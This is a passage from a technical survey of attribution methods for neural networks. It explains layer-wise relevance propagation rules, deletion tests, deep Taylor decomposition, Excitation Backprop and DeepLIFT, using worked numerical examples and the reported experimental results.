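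For logit A with α = 2 and β = 1 (LRP-α2β1), $h_1$ is the only positive contributor and receives 2 × 6 = 12, while $h_2$ is the only negative one and receives −6. The 12 then splits into 24 for $x_1$ and −12 for $x_2$. In $h_2$, $x_1$ contributes negatively and $x_2$ positively, so the −6 splits into 6 for $x_1$ and −12 for $x_2$. The total relevance is 30 for $x_1$ and −24 for $x_2$.

With α = 1 and β = 0 (LRP-α1β0), the rule ignores negative contributions. $h_1$ receives the whole 6 and passes all of it to $x_1$. In this version, also called the z+ rule, the fractions lie between 0 and 1, as in contribution propagation. A later rule uses a parameter γ to interpolate between LRP-0 and this one.

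| Rule | Relevance of $h_1, h_2, h_3$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (8, −2, 0) | 14 | −8 | 6 |
| LRP-ε with ε = 1 | (6.86, −1.71, 0) | 9.37 | −5.03 | 4.34 |
| LRP-α2β1 | (12, −6, 0) | 30 | −24 | 6 |
| LRP-α1β0 | (6, 0, 0) | 6 | 0 | 6 |

When a unit has positive relevance, LRP-α2β1 passes back twice as much positive relevance as negative. Bach and colleagues used this ratio to explain why their heatmaps for this setting were mostly positive. The rule can also increase the total absolute relevance from one layer to the next. In the example, this total is 6 at the output, 18 in the hidden layer and 54 at the input. In a larger network, messages of opposite sign often cancel at the same unit, which slows this growth.

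### Why conservation does not single out a rule

LRP-0, LRP-α2β1 and LRP-α1β0 all conserve relevance, but they assign $x_2$ shares of −8, −24 and 0 respectively. Setting $x_2$ to zero raises A from 6 to 14, so a share of 0 omits a real effect, though it is reasonable for someone who only wants to see the evidence in favour of A. The share of −24 has the right sign but is three times the size of the effect.

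Bach and colleagues recognised that conservation alone does not rule out misleading attributions and illustrated this with a linear classifier, whose score could be divided in proportion to the absolute value of each term. If the terms are 14 and −8, the score of 6 splits into about 3.8 and 2.2. The total is correct, but the second feature appears to support the class when it counts against it. To rule out such results, they required positive relevance to mean evidence for the class and negative relevance to mean evidence against it. They also suggested that, among the inputs that increase a unit's sum, a larger contribution should not receive a smaller share. The formulas above all satisfy this second condition but still give different results.

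Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that many formulas can satisfy, and left the choice of formula to the user. They described their own formulas as heuristic and left open whether distributing relevance in proportion to contributions has an analytical justification. Deep Taylor decomposition was an attempt to provide that justification.

### Biases and pooling layers

A bias is part of the sum $z_j$, so it receives a share of the relevance, but there is no input below it to which that share can be propagated. In the earlier case where $h_1$ has a bias of 1, LRP-0 leaves 2 of the logit's 8 with the bias, and the inputs still receive 14 and −8. Bach and colleagues mention redistributing the bias's share among the unit's inputs. Dividing it equally among the inputs of $h_1$ would change the attributions to 15 and −7. This restores the total of 8, but it attributes to the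 inputs something that does not depend on them. In LRP-αβ, a positive bias is included in the positive total and a negative bias in the negative total.

For max-pooling, Samek, Arras and colleagues give all the relevance to the largest input. Average pooling, which replaces neighbouring values with their mean, is a linear layer with equal positive weights, so the ordinary rules apply. If an average-pooling unit has inputs of 3, 1, 0 and 0 and a relevance of 8, LRP-0 gives them 6, 2, 0 and 0. With max-pooling, the first input would receive all 8. Samek, Arras and colleagues merge each batch-normalisation layer with the layer next to it before starting LRP, which leaves the network's output unchanged.

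### The starting value

Bach and colleagues assumed a classifier that detects an object when its score is above zero, so that a score of zero means complete uncertainty. For a classifier that outputs a probability, they proposed subtracting 0.5 from the output. For their ten-class digit network, they started the propagation from the logits.

With several classes, a logit of zero no longer means that the network is undecided. In the example network, logit A is 6 and logit B is 2. The network would be undecided if A fell to 2, but LRP explains the full 6.

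LRP can start from the score of any class, not only the winning one. *What is relevant in a text document?* describes redistributing each class's score separately. When a prediction is wrong, Samek, Arras and colleagues suggest starting from the correct class, which shows what evidence the network detected for that class. LRP-α1β0 gives attributions of 6 and 0 for logit A, and 0 and 2 for logit B.

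LRP-αβ can assign relevance with the wrong sign when the chosen logit is negative. Suppose one input contributes 3 to a logit and another contributes −5, so the logit is −2. LRP-0 correctly returns 3 and −5. LRP-α2β1 returns −4 for the input that raises the logit and 2 for the one that lowers it, so both signs are reversed.

### The experiments of Bach and colleagues

Bach and colleagues began with a task that has a known answer, training a bag-of-words classifier on small images to detect whether at least one polygon was present. Some images also contained circles, and the training data did not mark the position of any shape. They then explained the classifier's output on a larger picture, using relevance sharing for the lower layers and a Taylor expansion for the top one. Pixel scores were positive near polygons, weakly negative near circles, and close to zero in empty areas.

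In a few example photographs from PASCAL VOC 2009, a collection used in an image-recognition contest, heatmaps showed similar classifiers using some questionable evidence. Blue sky appeared to count in favour of "airplane", and the "cat" classifier responded to fur but also to wood and plaster with a similar texture.

For neural networks, Bach and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It has only ten classes, so a person can judge the evidence for and against each one. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,296 units, and the best reached 99.2% accuracy. They set white pixels to −1 and black pixels to 1 so that blank areas could also count as evidence. For an image of a 4, LRP-0 assigned the gap at the top of the digit positive relevance for "4" and negative relevance for "9", because a 9 has a stroke that closes the gap.

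They then tested whether the scores predicted the network's behaviour. They flipped pixels from black to white or white to black, starting with the most relevant, and recorded the average prediction for the roughly 2,000 threes and fours in the test set. The prediction for the correct digit fell quickly. It fell much more slowly when they started with the pixels whose relevance was closest to zero. Flipping only high-scoring pixels outside the written digit also had a strong effect, and could turn a 3 into an 8. A test that scored heatmaps by their overlap with the digit would have counted those pixels as errors.

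Bach and colleagues also computed relevance for a wrong class and flipped the pixels that counted against it. This made the network classify some threes as eights. When they tried to turn fours into nines the same way, they mostly got a noisy blob on top of a stick, and the prediction for "9" rose only moderately.

The flipping experiments show that LRP-0 separates important pixels from unimportant ones on digits. They do not show whether it does so better than other methods, because they compared pixels only within the same map. Bach and colleagues also acknowledged that digits slightly favoured their method. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives the same scores as gradient × input, so the evidence supports both methods equally.

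Bach and colleagues also explained an existing ImageNet network's classifications of photographs, without retraining it, using LRP-α2β1 and LRP-ε with ε set to 0.01 and 100. The highlighted areas included a rooster's comb and the red spots of a black widow spider. In a picture of a tabby cat, the road surface beneath the cat also received relevance, probably because its colour and texture resemble fur. The smaller ε produced the finest detail and the most negative relevance. Bach and colleagues suggested that units with nearly cancelling inputs generate much of the negative relevance, and that a large ε suppresses those units. They checked this on only a few images.

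One test of whether LRP merely detected edges used an image of a table lamp in front of heavily patterned wallpaper. The wallpaper received only low scores despite its many strong edges. Samek, Montavon and colleagues later reported using LRP maps to compare the relevance inside and outside the marked object for the 20 categories of PASCAL VOC 2007. Most of the relevance lay inside the object for airplanes and sheep, but the surroundings mattered much more for chairs and sofas.

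### Deletion tests and the comparison with gradient maps

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) extended pixel flipping to colour photographs in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* and used it to compare attribution methods. Photographs have no natural equivalent of flipping black to white, and Bach and colleagues had already pointed out that a grey box hides a flower but not a grey road. Samek and colleagues therefore replaced pixels with random values.

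The test divides an image into regions of 9 × 9 pixels and ranks them by their scores in the heatmap. It replaces the highest-ranked region with random colours, records the score of the predicted class, and continues down the ranking. If the heatmap has found the evidence that the network uses, the score should fall quickly. Tests of this kind are called deletion tests. Samek and colleagues summarised the fall by the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC),

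$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle,$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets stand for an average over all images. A larger AOPC is better.

One can run the same test on the example network by setting features to zero. All three conserving rules rank $x_1$ above $x_2$. Deleting $x_1$ first takes A from 6 to −4, and deleting $x_2$ as well takes it to 0. The drops from the original score are 0, 10 and 6, so the AOPC is 16/3, or about 5.3. The saliency map, (7, 8), ranks $x_2$ first. Deleting $x_2$ raises A to 14, and deleting $x_1$ as well takes it to 0, so the AOPC is about −0.7. The saliency map therefore scores worse than the conserving rules, but their attributions of (14, −8), (30, −24) and (6, 0) all score the same because the test uses only the order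 of the features.

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images each from ImageNet and two scene collections, SUN397 and MIT Places. One existing network classified the ImageNet photographs, and another, trained on MIT Places, classified both sets of scenes. The researchers replaced 100 regions per image, or 15.7% of its area, and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. They compared gradient maps, deconvnet maps, LRP-ε with ε set to 0.01 and 100, LRP-α2β1 and a random ranking.

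LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, and LRP-ε scored slightly higher than LRP-α2β1. The deconvnet came second and was clearly better than random. On SUN397, the gradient maps were worse than random. Samek and colleagues published these results as curves, without a table of values.

They did give numbers for a second measure, the file size of the heatmaps, reasoning that a good map should contain little noise and compress well. On ImageNet, the average PNG file was 177 kilobytes for the gradient, 164 for the deconvnet and 154 for LRP. The order was the same on the other two collections. But file size measures only how simple a map is, so a blank map would score best.

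The deletion results are stronger evidence, although all five researchers had also worked on the original LRP paper. They argued that the test does not depend on conservation and so did not favour LRP. However, they had removed the signs from the gradient maps, so a region that counted strongly against the class ranked as high as one that counted strongly for it. LRP kept its signs, and a map scores better on the test when it ranks supporting regions first. The researchers did not include gradient × input, which also has signs, so the comparison cannot show how much of LRP's lead came from its propagation rules.

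AOPC also depends on the network. Samek and colleagues measured it while training a network on CIFAR-10 and found that it correlated with the network's accuracy. A difference in AOPC between two networks may therefore reflect the networks more than the explanations.

A more general weakness of deletion tests is that the altered images are unlike the training data, since ordinary photographs do not contain square blocks of random colours. The network's score may fall because the blocks remove evidence, or because they add edges and textures that disrupt its processing. Comparing each method with a random ranking controls for the amount of noise, since every ranking replaces the same number of regions, but it does not control for position. Noise in the middle of an object may affect the network differently from noise in the sky.

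Samek and colleagues used a similar argument to explain why the gradient maps did so badly on SUN397. The network had been trained on MIT Places, and they suggested that its derivatives were unreliable on photographs from a different collection. If intact photographs can cause this problem, photographs covered with patches of noise probably can too. Kim and colleagues retrained the network on altered images in their test of RectGrad, so the alterations were part of its training data. But this kind of test measures how useful the deleted pixels are to the retrained network, which may rely on different evidence from the network that produced the heatmap.

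## Deep Taylor decomposition, 2015 to 2017

LRP had several propagation rules that conserved relevance, but no principle for choosing among them. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), Montavon, Bach and three colleagues set out to derive propagation rules from a principle. All five had worked on the original LRP paper.

Montavon and colleagues distinguished functional methods, which treat the network as one mathematical function and analyse it near the input, from message-passing methods such as LRP, which send scores back through the layers by a fixed rule. Backpropagation fits both descriptions, since it passes messages between layers and produces a derivative. They wanted a relevance method that also fit both descriptions, with propagation rules that follow from Taylor expansions.

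### Conservative, positive and consistent heatmaps

Deep Taylor decomposition starts with a function $f$ that is never negative and measures how much of an object an image contains, with zero meaning that the object is absent. A heatmapping method is *conservative* if the pixel relevances add up to $f(x)$ for every image $x$, *positive* if no pixel ever has negative relevance, and *consistent* if it is both. When $f(x) = 0$, a consistent method has to return an empty map, while a method that is only conservative could return positive and negative relevances that cancel.

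Positivity assumes that no pixel is evidence against the object. The example network violates this assumption because $x_2$ lowers logit A. The LRP-0 attributions, (14, −8), are conservative but not positive, while the LRP-α1β0 attributions, (6, 0), are both.

Consistency also does not guarantee a meaningful heatmap. Montavon and colleagues gave two absurd methods that satisfy it, one that spreads $f(x)$ evenly over all pixels and one that assigns all of it to the first pixel. They did not think anyone could list every property a meaningful heatmap needs, so they relied on the mathematical model behind the method to supply the rest, and chose the Taylor expansion as that model.

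### Expanding the whole network

Simonyan and colleagues had used a first-order Taylor expansion around the image itself. Montavon and colleagues instead expanded around a root point $\tilde{x}$, where $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$, so that

$$f(x) = \sum_i \underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)}_{R_i} + \varepsilon .$$

Each term in the sum belongs to one feature, so it can serve as that feature's relevance. The remainder $\varepsilon$ contains the higher-order terms. Montavon and colleagues left these out because most of them involve several features at once and are hard to divide among them.

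The root point serves as a reference input. For a classifier that detects buildings, a good root point would be the input photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky unchanged. The difference $x - \tilde{x}$ would then contain only the building, and the gradient would weight the building's pixels by their effect on the score.

In the example network, A equals $7x_1 - 8x_2$ near the input (2, 1), so every nearby point with $7x_1 = 8x_2$ is a root. The nearest root is about (1.63, 1.42), which gives relevances of 7 × 0.37 ≈ 2.60 and −8 × (−0.42) ≈ 3.40. The second feature now has positive relevance because its value is 1 rather than 1.42, and lowering $x_2$ increases A. The root (8/7, 1) leaves $x_2$ unchanged and gives relevances of 6 and 0.

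A point near zero, found by multiplying the input by a tiny fraction, gives (14, −8). Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) show in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* that this choice produces gradient × input, with no remainder, in every ReLU network without biases.

All three attributions add up to 6 and differ only because of the root point. Montavon and colleagues preferred the nearest root because it removes the object while changing the input as little as possible. For a smooth function, the gradient at the nearest root points in the same direction as $x - \tilde{x}$, so no feature receives negative relevance. The result is not conservative in general, because the remainder may not be zero.

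For deep networks, the nearest root also has the two drawbacks that Bach and colleagues had already noticed. The search for it is slow and can fail because the problem is not convex. Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues added in the 2017 journal version, *Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition*, that the root is often "imperceptibly different" from the input.

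Another reason is the noisy gradients of deep networks, described earlier. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) attribute this argument to a later paper by the same group. Samek and colleagues also point out that some units respond to only a few inputs and others to many. A prediction combines both kinds of effect, and one linear expansion can rarely capture them together.

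Expanding around a point very close to the input, in the direction in which the score falls fastest, takes less computation because it needs no search. This leads to sensitivity analysis, which scores each feature by its squared derivative, but the feature scores account for almost none of the output score. In the example network, moving by 0.001 times the gradient assigns 0.049 to $x_1$ and 0.064 to $x_2$, leaving 5.887 of the logit unattributed.

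### One expansion per unit

Deep Taylor decomposition replaces the single difficult expansion with many easy ones. Suppose that the backward pass has already assigned a relevance $R_j$ to unit $j$. Montavon and colleagues treat $R_j$ as a function of the activations $a_i$ in the layer below, choose activations $\tilde{a}^{(j)}$ at which this function is zero, and expand around them. The linear terms are the messages that unit $j$ sends down:

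$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{\partial R_j}{\partial a_i}\bigg|_{\tilde{a}^{(j)}} \left(a_i - \tilde{a}_i^{(j)}\right), \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}.$$

Each unit has its own root point, hence the superscript. If each expansion is conservative, so is the whole backward pass, and the same holds for positivity.

Montavon and colleagues first worked this out for a network with one layer of ReLU units whose activations add up to the score. They required every bias to be zero or negative, which guarantees that an all-zero input gives a score of zero, so a root exists.

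At the top of this network, the function to expand is the sum of the activations. The activations must sum to zero at a root, and ReLU outputs cannot be negative, so the only admissible root has every activation at zero. All the derivatives are 1, so each unit receives relevance equal to its own activation. If $h_1$ from the example network were in such a network, its relevance would be 4.

### From a search direction to a rule

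The next step divides a unit's relevance among its inputs. For an active unit in the one-layer network, $R_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j$. To find a root, one can start from the actual activations $a$ and move along a straight line given by a search direction $v$:

$$\tilde{a}^{(j)} = a - t\,v .$$

Along this line the unit's sum falls by $t \sum_i v_i w_{ij}$, so it reaches zero when $t = R_j / \sum_i v_i w_{ij}$. The derivative of $R_j$ with respect to $a_i$ is the weight $w_{ij}$, and $a_i$ differs from its value at the root by $t\,v_i$. Multiplying the two gives

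$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{v_i\, w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'}\, w_{i'j}}\; R_j .$$

An inactive unit has no relevance to pass on. For an active unit, any direction that changes the unit's sum gives a propagation rule that can be used without computing the root point.

The fractions add up to 1, so all these rules are conservative, even for units with a bias. If $h_1$ had a bias of −1, its activation would be 3, and the direction $v = a$ would give its inputs 4.5 and −1.5. LRP-0 would give them 6 and −2 and assign −1 to the bias. A rule is also positive if $v_i$ never has the opposite sign to $w_{ij}$, because then no fraction is negative.

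Montavon and colleagues chose the direction according to the values that the inputs can take.

**Inputs that can be any real number.** The shortest way to a root is along the weights themselves, $v_i = w_{ij}$, which gives the $w^2$ rule:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2}\, R_j .$$

The weights of $h_1$ are 3 and −2, so its inputs receive 9/13 and 4/13 of its relevance, or about 2.77 and 1.23. These fractions are the same for all input values, although the relevance of $h_1$ varies. The root point is about (1.08, 1.62).

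**Inputs that cannot be negative.** This is the case above any ReLU layer, and there the nearest root may be impossible. A unit with weights of 1 and 1 and inputs of 3 and 1 has its nearest root at (1, −1), but no ReLU outputs −1. Finding the nearest permitted root can be difficult, so Montavon and colleagues searched only along a line that is certain to contain one. They lowered the inputs with positive weights toward zero in proportion to their values and left the others alone. In symbols, $v_i = a_i$ if $w_{ij} > 0$ and $v_i = 0$ otherwise. This produces the z+ rule,

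$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\, R_j ,$$

where $w_{ij}^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. For $h_1$, the search lowers $x_1$ from 2 and keeps $x_2$ at 1. The sum $3x_1 - 2x_2$ reaches zero at the root point (2/3, 1). Only $x_1$ has changed, so it receives the whole 4 and $x_2$ receives nothing.

The search always succeeds because setting every input with a positive weight to zero leaves only negative contributions and a bias that is zero or negative, so the unit must be off. If the bias were positive, a unit could be active without any positive contribution, and the rule would have no input to assign the relevance to.

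**Inputs with a lower and an upper limit.** Pixels are the usual case. If feature $i$ lies between $l_i \le 0$ and $u_i \ge 0$, the search moves each input toward the limit that suppresses the unit, which is the lower one for a positive weight and the upper one for a negative weight. The resulting $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - u_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} \left(a_{i'} w_{i'j} - l_{i'} w_{i'j}^+ - u_{i'} w_{i'j}^-\right)}\, R_j ,$$

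where $w_{ij}^-$ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. If both inputs of $h_1$ must lie between 0 and 2, the search lowers $x_1$ toward 0 and raises $x_2$ toward 2. It reaches a root at (1, 1.5), and the shares are 3 and 1. The second feature receives positive relevance because it could have been higher and suppressed $h_1$ more. If the upper limit were 4 instead of 2, the shares would be 2 and 2, so the attribution depends on the permitted range as well as on the input.

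| Rule | Search direction for $h_1$ | Root point | Shares of $x_1, x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | (3, −2) | (1.08, 1.62) | 2.77, 1.23 |
| z+ | (2, 0) | (0.67, 1) | 4, 0 |
| $z^{\mathcal{B}}$, limits 0 and 2 | (2, −1) | (1, 1.5) | 3, 1 |
| LRP-0 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 6, −2 |

LRP-0 fits the same formula, with a search for the root point that runs straight toward the origin. The rule is conservative but not positive. Montavon and colleagues proved that the other three rules are consistent for the one-layer network.

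For non-negative inputs, the z+ rule is identical to LRP-α1β0, so a formula that Bach and colleagues had introduced as a heuristic now followed from a Taylor expansion. However, the derivation gave α = 1 and β = 0 rather than the α = 2 and β = 1 that they had used on photographs.

The input range alone does not determine the rule. Every root point in the table has non-negative coordinates, so a non-negative $h_1$ input space would allow all four. Sixt and Landgraf later proved that the theory constrains root points so little that it can justify any explanation.

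### Stacking the rules

The derivation so far requires a unit's relevance to equal its activation. In a deeper network, relevance also depends on the layers above, because a unit may respond strongly to a pattern that matters little for the chosen class. This makes the function to be expanded much more complicated, so Montavon and colleagues replaced it with a simpler one, which they called a relevance model, and proposed two versions.

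The *min-max* model is a small trained network. It predicts the relevance of a unit from the activations below it:

$$\hat{R}_k = \sum_j \max\Big(0,\; \sum_i a_i v_{ij} + c_j\Big), \qquad c_j = \min\Big(0,\; \sum_l R_l v_{lj} + d_j\Big).$$

Here $v_{ij}$, $v_{lj}$ and $d_j$ are learned parameters, and the $R_l$ are relevances from a higher layer. Those relevances set the bias $c_j$, which is never positive. A strongly negative bias switches off a detector when its pattern in the lower layer matches nothing relevant in the higher layer. The model has the same form as the one-layer network, so the same rules apply to it. It must be trained first, and its attributions are conservative only to the extent that it predicts the true relevance accurately.

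A large image network may already have taken weeks or months to train, so Montavon and colleagues also wanted a version with no additional training. Their *training-free* model assumes that relevance is the activation times a positive constant, $R_k = a_k c_k$. The z+ rule suggests this form. If it has already divided the relevance of the layer above, then

$$R_k = a_k \cdot \underbrace{\sum_l \frac{w_{kl}^+\, R_l}{\sum_{k'} a_{k'} w_{k'l}^+}}_{c_k} .$$

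The factor $c_k$ still contains activations, but Montavon and colleagues argued that it depends on them only weakly and treated it as fixed. Multiplying a ReLU unit by a positive constant multiplies its weights and bias by that constant. This does not move the root points, and the constant cancels from every fraction, so the rules for one layer carry over unchanged.

In the example network, the z+ rule assigns all of logit A's value of 6 to $h_1$. The activation of $h_1$ is 4, so the constant is $6/4 = 1.5$, and the relevance model is $1.5 \times (3x_1 - 2x_2) = 4.5x_1 - 3x_2$. Applying the z+ rule again assigns (6, 0) to the inputs, while the $w^2$ rule assigns about (4.15, 1.85).

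The factor treated as constant varies with the input here. Since $h_1$ is the only unit with a positive contribution to A, its true relevance near this input equals A, which is $7x_1 - 8x_2$. At (1.5, 1) the true value is 2.5, but the model gives 3.75. Expanding the true function around its nearest root would return the (2.60, 3.40) found earlier, not (4.15, 1.85). This network is a hard case for the approximation because one unit supplies all the positive evidence, but it shows that the layer-wise result need not match a Taylor expansion of the whole network.

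The assumption also restricts which rules one can combine. The z+ rule gives each input relevance in proportion to its activation, so the product form also holds in the layer below. The $w^2$ rule does not preserve this form, because it can assign relevance to a unit whose activation is zero. Montavon and colleagues therefore required the z+ rule in every layer except the first, where the $w^2$ or $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule could assign relevance to the pixels.

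For pooling layers, deep Taylor decomposition writes a unit's output as the sum of its inputs times a ratio, and makes one more approximation by treating that ratio as constant. For max-pooling over inputs of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the output is 3, the sum is 4 and the ratio is 0.75. The ratio stays the same if the inputs swap places or all double. The method then distributes relevance to the inputs in proportion to their activations, as LRP-0 does for average pooling, rather than giving it all to the largest input.

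### Experiments on digits

Montavon and colleagues tested the rules on images that each contained two MNIST digits side by side. At most one digit in each image was from 0 to 3, and any other digit was a distractor from 4 to 9. The network had to output 100 if the image contained a digit from 0 to 3, and 0 otherwise. The first network had the one-layer form used in the derivation, with 400 hidden units and no positive biases.

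They compared sensitivity analysis, a Taylor expansion of the whole network, and deep Taylor decomposition with the $w^2$ and $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rules. For the whole-network expansion, they accepted the nearest point where the score had fallen below a tenth of its original value instead of an exact root. All four methods put most of the relevance on the digit that the network had to detect. Sensitivity analysis also highlighted the image border, which contained no information. The whole-network expansion covered the digit incompletely. The $w^2$ maps were blurred and somewhat misaligned with the digit. The $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ maps were also blurred, but they were complete and well aligned.

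They then plotted the sum of the pixel relevances against the network's score for many images. The whole-network expansion lost a large fraction of the score. Both deep Taylor rules conserved the score and produced no negative relevance, as they had proved. This confirms that the code agrees with the theory, but it is little evidence that the right pixels received the relevance, because spreading the score evenly over the image would pass the same check.

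A second network had two layers of 400 ReLU units, with the first layer's outputs summed in groups of four. With the added depth, the maps from sensitivity analysis and the whole-network expansion became noisy and incomplete. The trained and training-free relevance models both gave complete maps of similar quality, so training the relevance model brought no visible benefit on this task. The training-free model conserved relevance exactly, while the trained model conserved it approximately.

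### Experiments on photographs

For photographs, Montavon and colleagues used two existing ImageNet networks, CaffeNet and GoogleNet, without retraining them. Because a root search over the whole network took too much computation at this size, they applied the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule to the first convolution and the z+ rule to all the layers above it, and skipped the normalisation layers in the backward pass. Both networks had positive biases, which the theory excludes. They treated each one as an extra input that absorbs a share of the relevance, so the pixels no longer received the full score.

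The deep Taylor maps highlighted a shark's dorsal fin, the flame above some matchsticks, the wheels of a motorbike and both frogs in one picture. Sensitivity analysis concentrated on a few pixels instead of covering the objects. Deep Taylor decomposition did worse on a scooter in a busy street and on overlapping sheep against a background of the same colour, where much of the relevance went to the background. The researchers attributed this to errors in both the network and the method, but could not separate the two.

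Montavon and colleagues showed only a few photographs and did not measure whether the highlighted pixels mattered to the networks. For a broader comparison of methods, they referred readers to the deletion tests by Samek, Binder and colleagues, but those tests covered LRP-ε and LRP-α2β1, not the z+ rule that deep Taylor decomposition relies on.

A supplement to the paper visually compared deep Taylor maps with LRP maps. Deep Taylor decomposition had no parameters to tune and its maps looked similar across all the networks, whereas LRP needed different settings for different networks. LRP-α2β1 worked well on CaffeNet, but its maps were too sparse on GoogleNet and contained a large amount of negative relevance on the digits.

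LRP's maps, however, were sharper, assigned very little relevance to irrelevant parts of the image, and showed less of the grid pattern that appears when a network's first filters move several pixels at a time. Montavon and colleagues could not explain these advantages and left the question to future work.

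## Excitation Backprop, DeepLIFT and PatternAttribution, 2016 to 2018

Deep Taylor decomposition derived its rules from the choice of a root point. Three other methods from the same years started from different problems. Excitation Backprop came from research on finding objects in crowded photographs. DeepLIFT deals with inputs that matter even though their gradient is zero, and PatternAttribution deals with weights that cancel noise instead of detecting anything.

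### Excitation Backprop

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, took their idea from Selective Tuning, a model of human vision. In that model, a goal such as finding an elephant sends a signal down through the visual system, and the units in each layer compete to pass it on. This produces a map with ones for the winners and zeros for the rest. Zhang and colleagues made the competition random and defined a unit's relevance as its probability of winning.

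One can picture a random walk that starts at the output unit of the chosen class and moves down one layer at a time. From unit $j$, it moves to input $i$ with probability

$$P(i \mid j) = \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}, \qquad P(i) = \sum_j P(i \mid j)\,P(j).$$

The walk uses only connections with positive weights, which Zhang and colleagues call excitatory. They assume that a higher activation means a more confident detection of a feature, so they exclude inputs with negative weights, which can only inhibit the unit.

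These probabilities are the fractions of the z+ rule. Excitation Backprop therefore divides a starting value of 1 exactly as LRP-α1β0 divides a logit. In the example network, a walk from A always passes through $h_1$ to $x_1$, which gives (1, 0), and a walk from B always passes through $h_2$ to $x_2$, which gives (0, 1). For photographs, Zhang and colleagues stopped the walk at an intermediate layer and added up the probabilities at each position. They stopped before the pixels because image networks usually subtract the average colour first, which makes some inputs negative, and the rule does not allow negative inputs.

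The map for one class often highlights objects of another class. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the map for "elephant" also covered the zebra. To correct this, Zhang and colleagues added an imaginary "non-elephant" output, whose weights are those of the elephant output with their signs reversed. They subtracted its map from the elephant map and set negative values to zero.

Suppose the walk from "elephant" ends on the zebra with probability 0.7 and on the elephant with probability 0.3, because many features respond to both animals. If the walk from "non-elephant" ends on them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the differences are −0.2 for the zebra and 0.2 for the elephant, so the contrastive map highlights the elephant even though the plain map favors the zebra. The contrastive map still needs only one pass through the layers below the top one, because the walk is linear in its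 starting signal. Sixt and colleagues note that the negative values enter only at the final layer, and they expect the maps to become insensitive to the class again in a network with more fully connected layers.

### Localization results

Zhang and colleagues tested the maps with what they called the Pointing Game. A method scores a hit if the highest point of its map falls on an object of the requested category, with a tolerance of 15 pixels. They used 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 and 40,137 from COCO, a collection of busier scenes with 80 categories. They also reported results for a difficult subset, in which the target covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. The average accuracies for GoogleNet, in percent, were:

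| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Deconvnet | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| LRP | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Excitation Backprop | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

Plain Excitation Backprop did about as well as the gradient, so nearly all of the method's lead over the gradient came from the contrast. Contrast also raised the deconvnet from 49.4% to 67.7% on the difficult VOC images. Excitation Backprop also depended on normalisation, as the contrastive version fell from 72.3% to 41.6% when Zhang and colleagues removed the denominator from the rule.

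The ranking reversed when the task was to draw a box around the main object in an ImageNet photograph. Plain Excitation Backprop had an error rate of 38.7%, compared with 41.6% for the gradient and 57.0% for contrastive Excitation Backprop. Contrast tends to leave only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough to place a point on the object but not to draw a box around all of it.

In a third experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to predict about 18,000 tags from about six million stock photographs, then used its maps to find the image regions that phrases in captions referred to. The top-ranked box was correct for 27.0% of the phrases. A system trained on marked regions from the captioned dataset reached 25.2% with the same candidate boxes, but it did better on small regions, with 21.8% correct compared with 18.4%.

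As with the ImageNet localisation contest, a map can fail these tests while describing the network correctly. Zhang and colleagues' map for "sink" pointed to the faucet, which often appears with a sink and may have been the network's evidence. In another photograph, the map for the tag "father" concentrated on the child, which they took as information about what the network had learned.

### DeepLIFT and the problem of saturation

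Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, proposed DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) to correct two faults of the gradient. The first is saturation. Consider a network that computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - p - q)$ and outputs $y = 1 - h$. The output rises with $p + q$ until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. At $p = q = 1$, both derivatives are zero, and setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1. Gradient × input and removing one feature at a time therefore both give $p$ and $q$ scores of zero, although the two inputs together raised the output from 0 to 1.

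The other fault of gradient × input is that its attributions jump at the threshold of a ReLU. A ReLU unit with one input, a weight of 1 and a bias of −10 outputs 0 for an input of 9.99 and 0.01 for an input of 10.01. Gradient × input assigns 0 to both the input and the bias in the first case, but 10.01 to the input and −10 to the bias in the second.

DeepLIFT avoids both by explaining how far the output lies from its value at a reference input. It runs the network on the actual input and on the reference, and records the difference $\Delta$ for every unit. The contributions of the inputs must add up to the difference in the output, so DeepLIFT is complete relative to its reference. To pass contributions backward, it uses multipliers:

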